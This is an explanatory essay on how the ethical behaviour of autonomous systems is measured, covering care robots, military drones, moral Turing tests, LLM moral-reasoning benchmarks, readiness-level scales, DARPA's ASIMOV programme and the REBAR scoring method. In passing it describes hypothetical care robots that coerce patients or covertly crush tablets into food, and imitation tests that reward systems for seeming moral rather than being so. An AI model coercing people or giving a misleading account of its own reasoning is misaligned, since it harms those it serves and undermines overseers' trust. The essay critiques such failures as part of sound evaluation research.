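# Measuring the Ethical Behaviour of Autonomous Systems and Finding Unanticipated Ethical Risks Before Deployment

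## Ethical behaviour as something to be measured

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses actions to carry out a task without a person approving each one. Examples include a drone that searches an area for a radar vehicle and decides where to look next, a self-driving car, and a robot that delivers medicine in a care home. Another is a software agent built on a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) that is given a goal, such as settling a customer's complaint, and reads files, sends messages and issues refunds to achieve it. Armed forces, companies and researchers want to know, before they use such a system, how ethically it will behave. Some of them want the answer as a number or a level, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV that aims to produce such a measure.

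In *Meaningful Human Command*, a paper on how soldiers work with robots, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) trace the most cited definition of an autonomous weapon to a US Defense Department directive, updated in 2023. Under that definition, a weapon is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". But there is no agreed benchmark for deciding when a weapon is fully autonomous, and most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum. A machine may steer itself but rely on a person to identify targets. Anyone testing an autonomous system therefore has to establish which choices the system makes itself.

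### Four properties that come apart

People who ask whether a system behaves as it should may mean any of four things. A system performs its task well if it reaches the goals its users set. It is safe if it does not cause injury or damage. It is lawful if it follows the rules that a state or another authority enforces. It is ethical if it treats the people it affects as good moral reasons require, whether or not a law demands it. Because much unethical conduct is also dangerous or illegal, evaluators can easily test for one of these qualities and report the result as if it measured another.

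A care robot's duties can conflict when a patient refuses medicine. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson describe programming a humanoid robot called Nao to bring patients their medication, remind them to take it and e-mail an overseer, typically a physician, if they do not. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the greatest good it could do, and how long the harm would take to develop and the good to be lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating three duties: to benefit the patient, to prevent harm, and to respect the autonomy of a patient whom the designers assume to be adult and competent. Reminding too often, or e-mailing too soon, can violate autonomy. A learning program derived the rule for weighing the duties by generalising from cases in which people had already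 settled the right decision. Under this rule, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

Suppose there were cruder robots in the same room. One is designed only to maximise the share of doses swallowed, so it crushes the tablet into the patient's yoghurt. The dose is correct and nobody gets hurt, so the robot scores well on the task and on safety in the narrow sense. But it has overridden a refusal that the law protects. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, does not allow a person to be treated as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise. In the United States, the federal rule for nursing homes, *Resident rights* (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, 2019), gives residents the right to refuse treatment and to exercise their rights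 free of coercion.

A second robot, cautious about the law, records the patient's refusal and leaves. It has not coerced her, but she might have mistaken the tablet for one that made her sick last week, and a single question would have cleared that up. In that case, most nurses would think that only respecting her right to refuse was too little. A third robot asks again every five minutes until she gives in. At some point that becomes coercion, but a right to be free of coercion does not specify how many reminders are allowed, and the robot could be behaving badly well before a court would call its behaviour unlawful.

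Most people would want a robot that asks the patient why she is refusing, explains the risk, accepts her answer and alerts the physician when real harm is close. That robot fails a test that counts doses taken. It may also have worse medical outcomes than the robot with the yoghurt, because a patient who keeps refusing may come to harm. An ethical score that simply adds task success and harm avoided would therefore rank the two robots in the wrong order.

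The confusion also appears in serious measuring instruments. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing the ethical performance of autonomous systems and applies it to a simulated drone. It grades scenarios from 1 to 5 by "ethical tension". Finding an object in an open field on a clear day is a 1, and finding it in a cluttered place in the rain is a 5. Rain can matter ethically, because a drone that can't see well may mistake one vehicle for another and get the wrong people hurt, but the same moral choice can arise in sunshine. In this example, at least, the scale mostly measures how hard the task is.

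### What the score belongs to

Assessors also need to state what a score applies to. It may apply to a component, such as the software that recognises vehicles, to the whole machine, to the machine together with its operators, or to the organisation that decides where and why to use the machine.

Diller and colleagues' test bench lets testers switch off a drone's image recognition and supply information about the scene that is either perfect or degraded by a known amount. A run with perfect information tests the software that decides what to do, while a run with the drone's own cameras tests the whole machine. A drone could make the right choices with perfect information and still report a farm truck as a radar vehicle when it relies on its cameras. The result with perfect information would help an engineer find the fault, but it would badly mislead a buyer who took it as an assessment of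 the whole drone.

Operators matter just as much. The Nao robot bases its calculation on figures that a physician enters. If the physician sets the possible harm too low, the robot will apply its principle correctly and still accept a dangerous refusal. Even a well-timed e-mail warning does not help if nobody reads it, which may happen in a care home that bought the robot to cut its night staff. Laboratory tests of the robot would not detect these problems. Language-model agents raise a similar difficulty. The same model can run one assistant that only drafts letters and another that moves money, so a score for the model does not measure how either assistant behaves.

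In armed forces, the layers are formal. Hepworth and colleagues describe mission command, an approach adopted by NATO, in which a commander sets the purpose, acceptable risk and desired outcome, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. They expect machines within this structure to change from tools into something like teammates. In the Australian doctrine they draw on, responsibility, authority and accountability belong to the commander. So a drone tested on its own could do well because it carries out its instructions with great care for bystanders, even if the decision to send it was indefensible.

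REBAR shows how easily the layers can be confused. Its five principles require systems and their use to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and their wording is mostly about people and institutions. Under "responsible", for instance, users must "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", and under "equitable" organisations must take deliberate steps against unintended bias. The scores, however, come from logs of a simulated drone, and nobody can tell from those logs whether a user exercised care. A high score under "responsible" means at most that the drone did what its testers had linked to responsible use.

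### Scales, reliability and validity

Most arguments about ethical scores depend on the vocabulary of measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that lets testers compare systems, such as a list of a hundred moral dilemmas with a marking scheme. A simulation is a computer model of a setting in which a system can act without real consequences, such as the rendered landscape over which the REBAR drone flies while testers increase the fog.

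An ordinal scale gives an order but not the size of the steps. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner in second place may be a fraction of a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale the steps are equal, as with degrees Celsius, where the rise from 10 to 20 is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. The difference matters because averaging makes sense on an interval scale but is doubtful on an ordinal one. Numbers that look evenly spaced can belong to either kind of scale. Diller and colleagues also rate difficulty from 0 to 100, and in their example table for vehicle detection, a rain level of 2 and a flying height of 1,700 metres both count as 30. Somebody chose that equivalence, and users of the framework can change it. The table doesn't guarantee that going from 30 to 40 adds as much ethical difficulty as going from 80 to 90.

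Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under similar conditions. Validity is the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is reliable but not valid.

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests applied to language models, covers research with the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Models can appear to reason at the theory's highest stage, but their performance drops substantially when the language or wording of the prompt changes. The review takes this as a sign that the models match the form of good answers without reasoning from principles. It is at least as much a reason to doubt the test, because a single score is a poor basis for a decision if translating the questionnaire changes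 that score a good deal.

Validity is harder to check, as a recent dispute shows. In 2025 Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a list of points that a good written analysis should cover. Philosophers wrote the lists, and an automated judge checks a model's answer against each point. Even the best models missed many points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the benchmark was measuring something other than moral reasoning. They asked the models to write the lists themselves and checked how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists contained. On a sample of 100 cases, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 70.9 to 89.0, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 68.2 to 88.0. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' points broke the benchmark's own rule that points should be general.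 Rewriting those points raised the models' scores on the original task by an average of 18.4.

That is good evidence that the original scores understated what the models knew, but weaker evidence that the new ones measure moral reasoning. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 86.2 on list-writing, ahead of Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.6. On the original written answers, LLaMA scored 53.5 and Gemini 71.9. The list-writing test may therefore largely measure the ability to list many considerations, which is useful but different from weighing them. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish the knowledge that a list displays from the ability to organise it into a sound answer. Both versions of the test also score text about what someone should do, so neither tests whether a system that gives good answers acts from good reasons, or acts well at all.

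### The moral Turing test

In an early proposal from 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a Turing test restricted to conversation about morality. A judge would exchange messages with a person and a machine, and the machine would count as a moral agent by this criterion if judges could not identify it more often than by chance. Philosophers disagree about what makes an act right, but they would not have to agree before the test could be used.

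The three themselves recognised that talking about morality is different from acting morally, so they considered a version in which judges compare descriptions of what a person and a machine had actually done, with identifying details removed. But judges might then pick out the machine because it behaved consistently better than people do, and it would be odd to fail it for that. The three therefore arrived at the comparative moral Turing test, in which judges say which of the two is less moral. The machine passes if the judges do not rank it below the human.

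More than twenty years later, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believe was the first systematic trial of both ideas. Just under 300 US adults read ten pairs of short passages on why some act, such as an armed robbery, was or was not wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and a university student wrote the other, with the researchers picking the best student answers. Without knowing that a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one of each pair, participants identified the computer's passage more often than chance would predict, possibly because GPT-4's answers were too good. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed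 the original one.

Imitation is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, on no set topic. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites a study that compared GPT-4o's moral reasoning with that of an expert ethicist, rather than with that of students. Participants rated GPT-4o's slightly higher. But passing such tests is not enough to measure a machine's ethics.

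Before any of these results, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argued in *Against the moral Turing test* that passing such a test is not enough. A test built on imitation rewards a system for seeming moral to a judge, which leaves room for deception and for poor reasoning behind acceptable answers. With a language model attached, the care robot that nags every five minutes could give a moving account of why a patient's refusal deserves respect, but that account might have no connection with the code that sets the timer. A relative who asks why the robot kept her mother awake needs an answer that describes what really happened inside the machine. Arnold and Scheutz want verification instead. They argue that designers should build systems whose decisions rest on explicitly represented norms, so that other people can inspect them and hold someone to account. The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn disagrees,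 and defended the idea of a moral Turing test in *The Moral Turing Test*. Diane Proudfoot took the matter up in 2024, and Bohn replied in 2025.

Verification suits the Nao robot, which has three duties and one written principle. It is much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote as norms. Testers mostly have to observe what such an agent does in situations they have chosen and count the results, so their choice of situations limits what they can learn. Anderson and Anderson thought it close to impossible to foresee every decision a robot might face, so they gave robots principles instead of a rule for each case. People who write tests have no better foresight than people who build robots. This leaves open whether ethical behaviour can be scored on a scale that means the same for a drone, a care robot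 and a software agent, and whether testing can find risks that nobody had listed.

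## Readiness levels as a shared scale for ethics

Engineers already share a scale for how mature a technology is, called Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs). *The MultiRATE Holistic Readiness Level framework for civil security technologies* (Unzueta, Darra and colleagues, 2026) traces the scale to NASA in the 1970s, where managers needed a way to control risk in complex space missions. It has nine levels. At TRL 1, scientists have observed the basic principles behind a technology. At TRL 4, the technology works in a laboratory. At TRL 6, its developers have demonstrated it in a relevant environment, and at TRL 7 in an operational one. At TRL 8, the system is complete and qualified, and at TRL 9 it has worked in real operations. A camera that sees through smoke might reach TRL 4 on a workbench, TRL 7 on a drone over a burning building, and TRL 9 once fire brigades have relied on it during ordinary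 shifts.

The US Defense Department, the European Space Agency and the European Union all adopted the scale, which has clear practical uses. A buyer comparing two offers can ask for the TRL of each and reject anything below 7 without understanding the optics. A test engineer can use the level to work out what kind of environment the next trial needs. A commander who hears that a sensor is at TRL 5 knows that nobody has yet used it in the field. The levels are coarse, but they rest on events that an outsider can check, such as whether somebody has flown the camera over a real fire. Levels of ethical readiness would need to rest on something equally easy to check.

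*Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the call for proposals that opened DARPA's ASIMOV program, suggested that Autonomy Readiness Levels (ARLs) could give military testers a common language for how ethically an autonomous system can act. DARPA modelled ARLs on TRLs and the manufacturing readiness levels of the 1990s. Other researchers have since used the word "readiness" for different purposes. Two separate scales are now called Ethics Readiness Levels (ERLs). One grades whether a technology is developed enough for detailed ethical questions, and the other grades how much ethical thinking went into a product's design.

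The abbreviations are also confusing because the same letters can stand for different ideas, a problem Unzueta and colleagues call a "Tower of Babel". For example, ARL meant "acceptance readiness level" in work on farm technology and "adoption readiness level" at the US Department of Energy before DARPA gave it a third meaning.

### What DARPA proposed to grade

DARPA explained its plan by comparing it to the National Electrical Code, the US rules for safe wiring. DARPA calls the whole code a standard, meaning a measure or norm for comparing things. An electrician wiring a factory needs only the parts that apply to factories, and that selection is a reference. A particular safety problem in the factory is an instance, and the electrician's way of dealing with it is an approach. In ASIMOV, the reference covers autonomous weapons. An instance might be a drone's search for a vehicle on the ground,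 and an approach is the particular software that carries it out.

Contractors were to use the reference to rate how ethically difficult an instance is and how ethically an approach performs in it. Both ratings matter because avoiding harm to civilians in an empty desert is little evidence that software would behave ethically in a harder situation.

An ethical benchmark for lethal weapons does not cover everything that less demanding uses require. DARPA chose them because it considered them the most demanding case and so the highest bar for any ethical benchmark. Such a benchmark has to deal with proportionate force, no-strike lists and people standing near a target, but it has no reason to cover how often a care robot may remind a patient who has refused her tablets.

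The programme builds on the Defense Department's five principles for AI, the same five that Diller and colleagues use in REBAR. DARPA gave an example of what each could mean in a test:

- Responsible: the operators and the system took the care that the situation called for.
- Equitable: the developers took deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- Traceable: the developers used transparent methods that others can audit.
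- Reliable: the system can disengage or shut down when it behaves in unintended ways.
- Governable: the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences.

Contractors had to break these principles down into things a test could record, then define levels for each principle. This would produce grades such as "Responsible ARL5" and "Equitable ARL8". DARPA's examples for "equitable" and "traceable", though, describe what developers did rather than how a drone flies. So ARLs mainly grade behaviour, but to some extent they also grade the design process, which is the subject of one of the ERL scales.

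### Looking inside the system

Engineers call a system a black box if testers judge it by its outputs alone, a white box if they can see all of its workings, and a grey box if they can see some of them. DARPA required white-box software in the first phase of ASIMOV and at least a sufficiently grey box in the second. It also asked contractors to specify "test ports", points where testers can read information the software used to reach its decision.

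A drone may hold its fire near a hospital because it recognised the hospital, or because it lost the target among parked cars. Only the first reason gives anyone grounds to trust the drone near the next hospital. DARPA's list of possible observables therefore includes people, property, weather, the no-strike list, the estimate of collateral damage and whether the drone had an alternative. The agency hoped that testers might one day count ethical hits, misses and false alarms as they now do for software that classifies images.

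However, an engineer with access to every number in a large neural network may still not know whether the network represented the building as a hospital. The requirement works best for software with separate steps for finding a target, checking the rules and estimating harm, so it may favour software built that way. That could be good, but a buyer should know that a low level may be due more to missing test ports than to bad conduct.

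DARPA planned two phases of twelve months each. Contractors would test software in simulated scenes with artificial camera, laser and radar data, and the government might collect real sensor data in the second phase to check the simulations. The contractors would set thresholds for the lower levels by the end of the first phase and for the higher levels in the second, using harder scenarios. In some of these, civilians are close to the target. Others involve perfidy, where the enemy pretends to have protected status in order to attack, for example by faking a surrender.

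DARPA wanted the programme to produce a template for one class of weapons, which later programmes could build on. It did not intend the programme to develop a comprehensive set of ARLs, write a formal standard, or produce a scale on which a drone, a care robot and a software agent could all receive comparable levels.

### How DARPA would judge the benchmarks

DARPA set three metrics to help decide whether a contractor's work deserved further funding. All of them grade the benchmark. None grades a weapon.

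Coverage is the share of cases that the benchmark can assess. If a contractor runs 1,000 instances and the benchmark accurately measures 800 of them, coverage is 80%. The target was 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second, and DARPA expected the users of the benchmark to identify more than 100 conditions that it should cover. DARPA explained "accurately" as "correctly, or without outputting an error", but a benchmark can run without an error and still give the wrong result. A program that prints "level 4" for every scene never outputs an error, so it would have 100% coverage under the weaker definition.

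Repeatability is supposed to show how the scores respond to small changes in the test. DARPA's example has 50 similar instances with minor variations, such as a missing test port or radar data in place of infrared. If 30 return the same scores, repeatability is 30/50, or 60%, which falls short of the first-phase target of 68% and well short of the 95% required in the second. (The targets look like the shares of a bell curve that lie within one and two standard deviations of the average, though DARPA did not explain where they came from.)

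DARPA defined repeatability as the number of times the benchmark returns the correct level, divided by the number of trials, but in its example it counted matching scores. If a drone deserves level 2 for responsibility and the benchmark gives it level 6 in all 50 variations, the benchmark's repeatability is zero by the definition and 100% by the count in the example. A contractor could therefore pass the matching test with a benchmark that is consistently wrong. Applying the stricter definition would require already knowing the correct level, and an agreed way to find that level would reduce the need for the benchmark.

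Some scores also ought to change. If a drone can't tell a child from a dog by radar, it should get a lower level with radar than with infrared, even though an engineer may consider the switch minor. A contractor who is rewarded for stable scores has a reason to keep that difference out of them.

Compactness measures how far the contractor has simplified the benchmark. If the full version needs 100 inputs and a reduced version performs nearly as well with 40, compactness is 100/40, or 2.5. DARPA left the compactness target open, but the reduced version had to keep 90% of the coverage achieved in the first phase and match the second phase's repeatability. A contractor who had only just met the first-phase coverage target of 80% would therefore need only 72% coverage in the reduced version, although the second-phase target was 95%.

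Simplifying a benchmark can make it miss serious failures, and the ratio does not account for this. DARPA wanted contractors to calculate an "impact factor" for each observable to help them decide what to drop. If a white flag appears in one scenario out of a thousand, removing the observable for white flags would hardly change the average score, so it might be among the first they drop. The benchmark would then fail to detect an attack on people who are trying to surrender. Whether this happens depends on how contractors calculate impact. An average over ordinary scenarios would be a poor choice for a programme that also aims to identify unanticipated risks.

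### Readiness for ethical questions

*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (De Jong, 2025) addresses when to examine the ethics of a new technology. Ethicists who start very early may spend their effort on consequences that never arrive, but if they wait until the consequences are plain, companies and governments may have invested too much to change course. De Jong therefore proposes matching the kind of ethical question to the technology's stage of development. The paper's ERLs grade how ready a technology is for detailed ethical scrutiny.

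At TRLs 1 to 3, when nobody knows whether a technology will work or what people will do with it, the ethics readiness level is low. De Jong recommends "meaning-oriented" ethics at this stage. Ethicists study the promises people make about the technology, who gets to make them, who would live with the results, and which concepts the technology might unsettle. At TRLs 4 to 6, the actual devices and uses become clearer, and "outcomes-oriented" ethics, the study of consequences, becomes more useful. At TRLs 7 to 9, people are starting to use the technology, so ethicists can examine its real effects in detail.

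A high level on this scale therefore does not mean that a technology is ethical. De Jong chose "ethics readiness" over "ethical readiness" because the latter might suggest that a technology agrees with ethical values. The anti-personnel landmine would get a very high level because armies have used it for generations, and doctors, lawyers and historians have documented what it does to people who step on it.

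De Jong tried the scale on quantum technologies, which exploit the behaviour of matter at very small scales. He places quantum computing and quantum communication at TRLs 1 to 3 and quantum sensing considerably higher, and concludes that ethicists should for now concentrate on the visions that surround quantum computers. But de Jong also mentions that large quantum computers could undermine the encryption that now protects data, a specific outcome that people could foresee long before anyone had built such a machine. Some consequences follow from what a technology is for, so ethicists can discuss them before a prototype exists. De Jong partly allows for this, noting that an unlikely outcome may deserve serious attention if its impact would be vast and that factors besides ethics readiness can affect the choice of method.

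These ERLs normally rise with the TRL, so a buyer who knows one can usually guess the other. The scale is more useful as a guide to which questions to ask than as a new measurement.

### Ethical reflection in the design

*Ethics Readiness of Artificial Intelligence* (Adomaitis, Israel-Jost and Grinbaum, 2025) describes Ethics Readiness Levels, a four-level scale that tracks how a design team puts ethical reflection into practice. A framework by Unzueta and colleagues, including Adomaitis and Grinbaum, contains a closely related scale for law, privacy and ethics. At level 1 of that scale, the team has identified the ethical, legal and privacy issues its system raises. At level 2, it has worked out how these issues interact, for instance where better security would make the system harder for some people to use. At level 3, it has built its answers into the design. At level 4, it has mechanisms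 for holding people accountable, along with any benchmarks and certificates that apply.

The assessment is a conversation based on a questionnaire. In Adomaitis and colleagues' version, the questions branch so that the team gets the ones that suit its technology and field. The related scale has more than 200 indicators, which assessors answer yes or no. The indicators come in blocks on general technology ethics, AI, law enforcement and personal data, and a project uses only the relevant blocks.

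In *Ethics Readiness of AI*, Adomaitis and colleagues tried their method on a program that generates sketches of faces for police and an industrial robot that works alongside people. According to a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, an evaluation starts at a perfect 4, assessors subtract points for risks, and the team can regain points by addressing them. The lowest-scoring block sets the overall result. OwnYourAI reports that the sketch generator first scored below zero, which put it at level 0. A year and several pilot programmes later, it scored 2.38, after the team had improved data security and addressed the danger that police would rely too much on the sketches.

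The robot, which works on a circuit board production line, did well from the start on safety and ergonomics but badly on data protection, transparency and worker training. The block that initially scored lowest, on the EU's AI Act, rose from 1.705 to 2.705 between evaluations. The overall score rose only to 2.300 because the block on data protection law stayed at 2.300.

The method deserves credit because engineers changed their designs, which many ethics checklists do not achieve. Still, the sketch team would have learned a good deal from a year of pilots without any questionnaire, and no second team worked without one for comparison. A police force also can't tell from the scores whether the sketches became more accurate or are worse for some groups of suspects than for others.

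A more basic weakness is that a team starts with a perfect score and loses no points for a risk that the questionnaire omits and nobody in the room thinks of. A well-run project with an ordinary list of questions could therefore reach a high level while its product still has an unanticipated risk. DARPA's levels have a similar gap, since a benchmark covers only the conditions that its designers and users have identified, but a test run can still end in an accident that nobody expected.

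### One drone on all three scales

A hypothetical drone searches a road for military vehicles and attacks them. Its camera and recognition software have been in service for ten years, and researchers have interviewed many of the people who live under its flight paths. It ranks near the top of de Jong's scale because its effects are about as well known as those of any weapon.

The manufacturer has also been conscientious. It brought in ethicists before building the first prototype, recorded the conflict between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians, fitted a remote shut-off, kept complete logs and obtained every available certificate. Assessors using the questionnaire of Adomaitis and colleagues would find few reasons to deduct points and would award a level close to 4.

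Then testers run the drone through a thousand simulated approaches to a town on market day. In a large share of them, it attacks a military lorry stopped in a queue beside a bus full of people. The software estimates harm from the buildings around a target and does not account for vehicles. The drone's ARL for responsible use in a crowded town should be very low, however good its paperwork is.

Three engineers in a hurry could build a rival drone with the same technology, without speaking to an ethicist or keeping any records. Their drone never fires when its camera shows a person or vehicle that it can't identify, and it harms nobody in the same thousand runs. It would deserve a good grade for its conduct in town and a bad one for traceability, and the team would score near zero on the questionnaire. De Jong's level would be the same for both drones because they belong to the same mature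 technology.

ARLs can also fall when only the location changes. The manufacturer's drone might earn a high level over open desert and a low one over the town, because the level applies to a system in a particular use. An advertised "ethics readiness level 4" is almost meaningless to a buyer without the name of the scale and, if it grades behaviour, the place and task. Of the three scales, only ARLs address how the machine will act, which is what most buyers and commanders want to know, but they are also the hardest to produce.

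### Whether readiness suits AI

All three proposals draw on the success of TRLs, but TRLs fit AI rather badly. Unzueta and colleagues point out that a TRL describes the maturity of a single component. It does not cover the risks of combining several technologies into a larger system, even when each is mature, and it leaves out most of the social and legal conditions for using such a system. Because AI depends heavily on data, other researchers have added separate readiness levels for algorithms and for data.

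A deeper problem is that the scale assumes a system keeps the level it has reached. A radar that reached TRL 9 last year is normally still at TRL 9, but a software agent built on a language model may behave differently next month because its supplier has updated the model. The agent may also be at one level for drafting letters and another for issuing refunds. Each new version or use therefore requires a new assessment, which removes much of the convenience of a single number, especially when updates arrive faster than testers can work. The problem is worse for ethical behaviour, because moving a system to a new town can undo years of apparent progress.

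Researchers also have no collection of projects with known, correct readiness levels against which to check a scale. *RAIL* (2026), an automatic classifier of AI readiness, used language models to assign levels to master's and doctoral theses from a research centre called CIDETEC. It compared the original TRLs, an existing adaptation for AI and a new scale of its own, using either a single model or a panel of AI agents as the grader. The researchers could not calculate accuracy, so they relied partly on whether the results were plausible. A thesis usually ends with a proof of concept or a prototype, so its level should be low or middling. This check would catch a scale that rated student projects as ready for market, but it would miss one that was regularly wrong by a level or two, and buyers often base decisions on differences of that size.

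Asking people for their judgement does not settle the matter either. *Whose readiness counts?* (2026) surveys how prepared people think different sectors are for AI and robotics, and examines disagreement within and between sectors. Among other things, respondents rated preparedness in ethical awareness and cyber security, as well as the readiness of applications in three fields. The researchers then estimated how likely a respondent was to rate a field 4 or 5, the two high ratings.

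| Ratings for ethics and cyber security | Biomedical | Manufacturing | Hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 3 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Both 5 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

People who are confident about ethics and security tend to be confident about the applications too. The researchers warn that this is an association between perceptions, and that better ethics would not necessarily make applications readier. Respondents may have noticed a real connection, but they may also be carrying a general optimism or pessimism from one question to the next. If expert panels do the same, a panel's grade for a drone's ethical readiness could partly reflect its members' general attitude to drones. A scale could still be useful, but this is a strong reason to base its levels on recorded behaviour rather than on impressions.

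### Who sets the levels

In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced that it had awarded ASIMOV contracts to seven organisations: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Lockheed Martin, Saab and RTX, the parent company of RTX Technology Research Center, make weapons. The call for proposals required contractors to define the number of levels for each principle, what each level means, which observables it requires and how to score it.

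One objection to the scale is that companies hoping to sell autonomous weapons are helping to write it, and buyers may one day use it to grade those weapons. Even a manufacturer that doesn't cheat could skew the scale, because its engineers know which observables their own systems can supply and may sincerely regard those as the natural ones to require. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes an early draft of the levels, in which a number stands for legal compliance and an optional letter for ethical capability beyond the law. The paper had DARPA funding and two co-authors from Lockheed Martin. Under its design, a weapon could have a high number and no letter, and a hurried buyer would probably look only at the number.

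DARPA planned some real safeguards. A government team would evaluate the benchmarks independently. An advisory group on ethical, legal and social implications would contribute views not based on military values, and a panel from the open-source community would examine interim versions at least twice a year. DARPA promised that the work would be public and said it intended the eventual tools to be open for anyone to test. Weapons makers also know things about their machines that a committee of philosophers does not. But the advisers comment on levels that others have drafted, and the people most likely to die in a mistaken attack have no role in the arrangement DARPA described.

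T. J. Klausutis, the agency's programme manager for ASIMOV, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." He hoped it would at least help researchers reach consensus and refine their questions. Some critics reject any attempt to quantify ethics. Klausutis thought it was very hard but that the stakes justified trying.

If the contractors started around the time of the announcement and went through both phases without a break, they would finish around the end of 2026. However, DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, describes the benchmarks in the future tense and gives neither results nor an end date. Researchers still use the five principles. Diller and colleagues, who published the REBAR framework in May 2026, want to treat each principle as a continuous measure of readiness rather than a box to tick.

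DARPA also wanted the harder scenarios to include decisions to attack that conform to Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. But Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has shown that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. Tan wants the department to update its definitions rather than replace them. Until it does, two offices could disagree about whether a particular drone needs an ARL.

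Meanwhile, the armed forces are reorganising around these machines. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, the project's leaders issued a memo setting near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

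## How an ethical score is computed from test runs

When the software company Kitware won a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract, it promised that tests in hundreds of synthetic scenarios would produce "a robust estimate of how ethical the system is" (Kitware, 2024). Its team has since published REBAR, including the arithmetic, so readers can check what kind of estimate it produces. REBAR takes a mission, a description of a place and the software that flies a drone. It returns an Autonomy Readiness Level, on a difficulty scale that runs up to about 100, and a pass rate, which Diller and colleagues call "confidence".

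### From five principles to 135 observables

No sensor measures responsibility, so Diller and colleagues break each of the Defense Department's five principles down into observables that a program can read from a log. They split each principle into key attributes, which are testable criteria for a particular mission, then split each attribute into behaviours and each behaviour into observables. For example, the attribute of object detection includes the behaviour of detecting objects that matter to the task, and one observable for that behaviour is detecting a specific vehicle. For a drone that searches for military equipment, they derived 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables from the five principles.

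An attribute can count towards several principles, so a faulty camera might lower a drone's results under both "responsible" and "reliable", and a buyer could mistake one defect for two. Observables also only slightly outnumber behaviours, so many behaviours must either share observables or depend on a single one.

People make all these divisions. Diller and colleagues admit that turning ethical principles into measurements can be "subjective, ambiguous, and variable", yet they call the resulting score objective. A computer will apply the divisions the same way every time, but if the people who made them forgot that someone might be sitting in a parked car, every run will repeat the omission.

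### From a written scene to a simulated flight

A test engineer first describes the mission and the scene in ordinary English. Prose2JSON, a tool that uses a language model, turns the description into a specification that a simulator can read. The engineer can include ranges, such as one or two vehicles between 20 and 40 metres away, and the tool produces the variations.

A second program then varies the settings methodically and can expand one scene into tens of thousands. For each version, a solver places the vehicles and people at the right distances without overlap. The drone's software flies the mission in Falcon, Duality's photorealistic simulator. A flat overhead simulation with a simple substitute for the drone's software can be used instead and needs fewer resources. During a flight, the drone and the simulator both write logs at fixed intervals, and the scoring program uses them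 to check what the drone detected and did.

The translation from English is a weak point. Suppose an engineer writes that a family is waiting near a radar vehicle and the language model puts them 300 metres away. Every variation of the scene could contain the same mistake, and the drone would score well for sparing people who were never in danger. Diller and colleagues give no error rate for this step, so a careful tester would check a good sample of the scenes before trusting any score.

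### How a failure can raise the level

Every observable has a threshold for success. In Diller and colleagues' example, a drone passes on vehicle recognition if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which the vehicle is visible. A detection counts only if the software gives it a confidence of at least 0.35.

A drone that passes gets a score equal to the difficulty of the observable in that scene, plus a small adjustment for how well it did. The adjustment is four times the difference between the drone's result and the threshold. If the difficulty is 30, the threshold is 50%, and the drone detects the vehicle in 90% of frames, it gets 30 + 4 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 31.6. A drone that fails gets no score for that observable, rather than a zero.

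The scores then move up the graph. A behaviour gets the lowest score among the observables that the drone passed, an attribute gets the lowest score among its behaviours, and so on up to the principles. The program keeps the pass rate separately.

Diller and colleagues illustrate this with one attribute and two runs, leaving out the small adjustment. The attribute has two behaviours. The first depends on two observables with difficulties of 30 and 80, and the second on one observable with a difficulty of 50. In the first run, the drone passes all three observables. The first behaviour scores 30 and the second scores 50. The attribute's score is the lower of the two, 30, and its pass rate is 100%.

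In the second run, the drone fails the easiest observable. That observable is left out of the calculation, so the first behaviour now scores 80. The second behaviour still scores 50, so the attribute scores 50, with two passes out of three. Averaged over both runs, the drone has a level of 40 and a pass rate of 83.3%.

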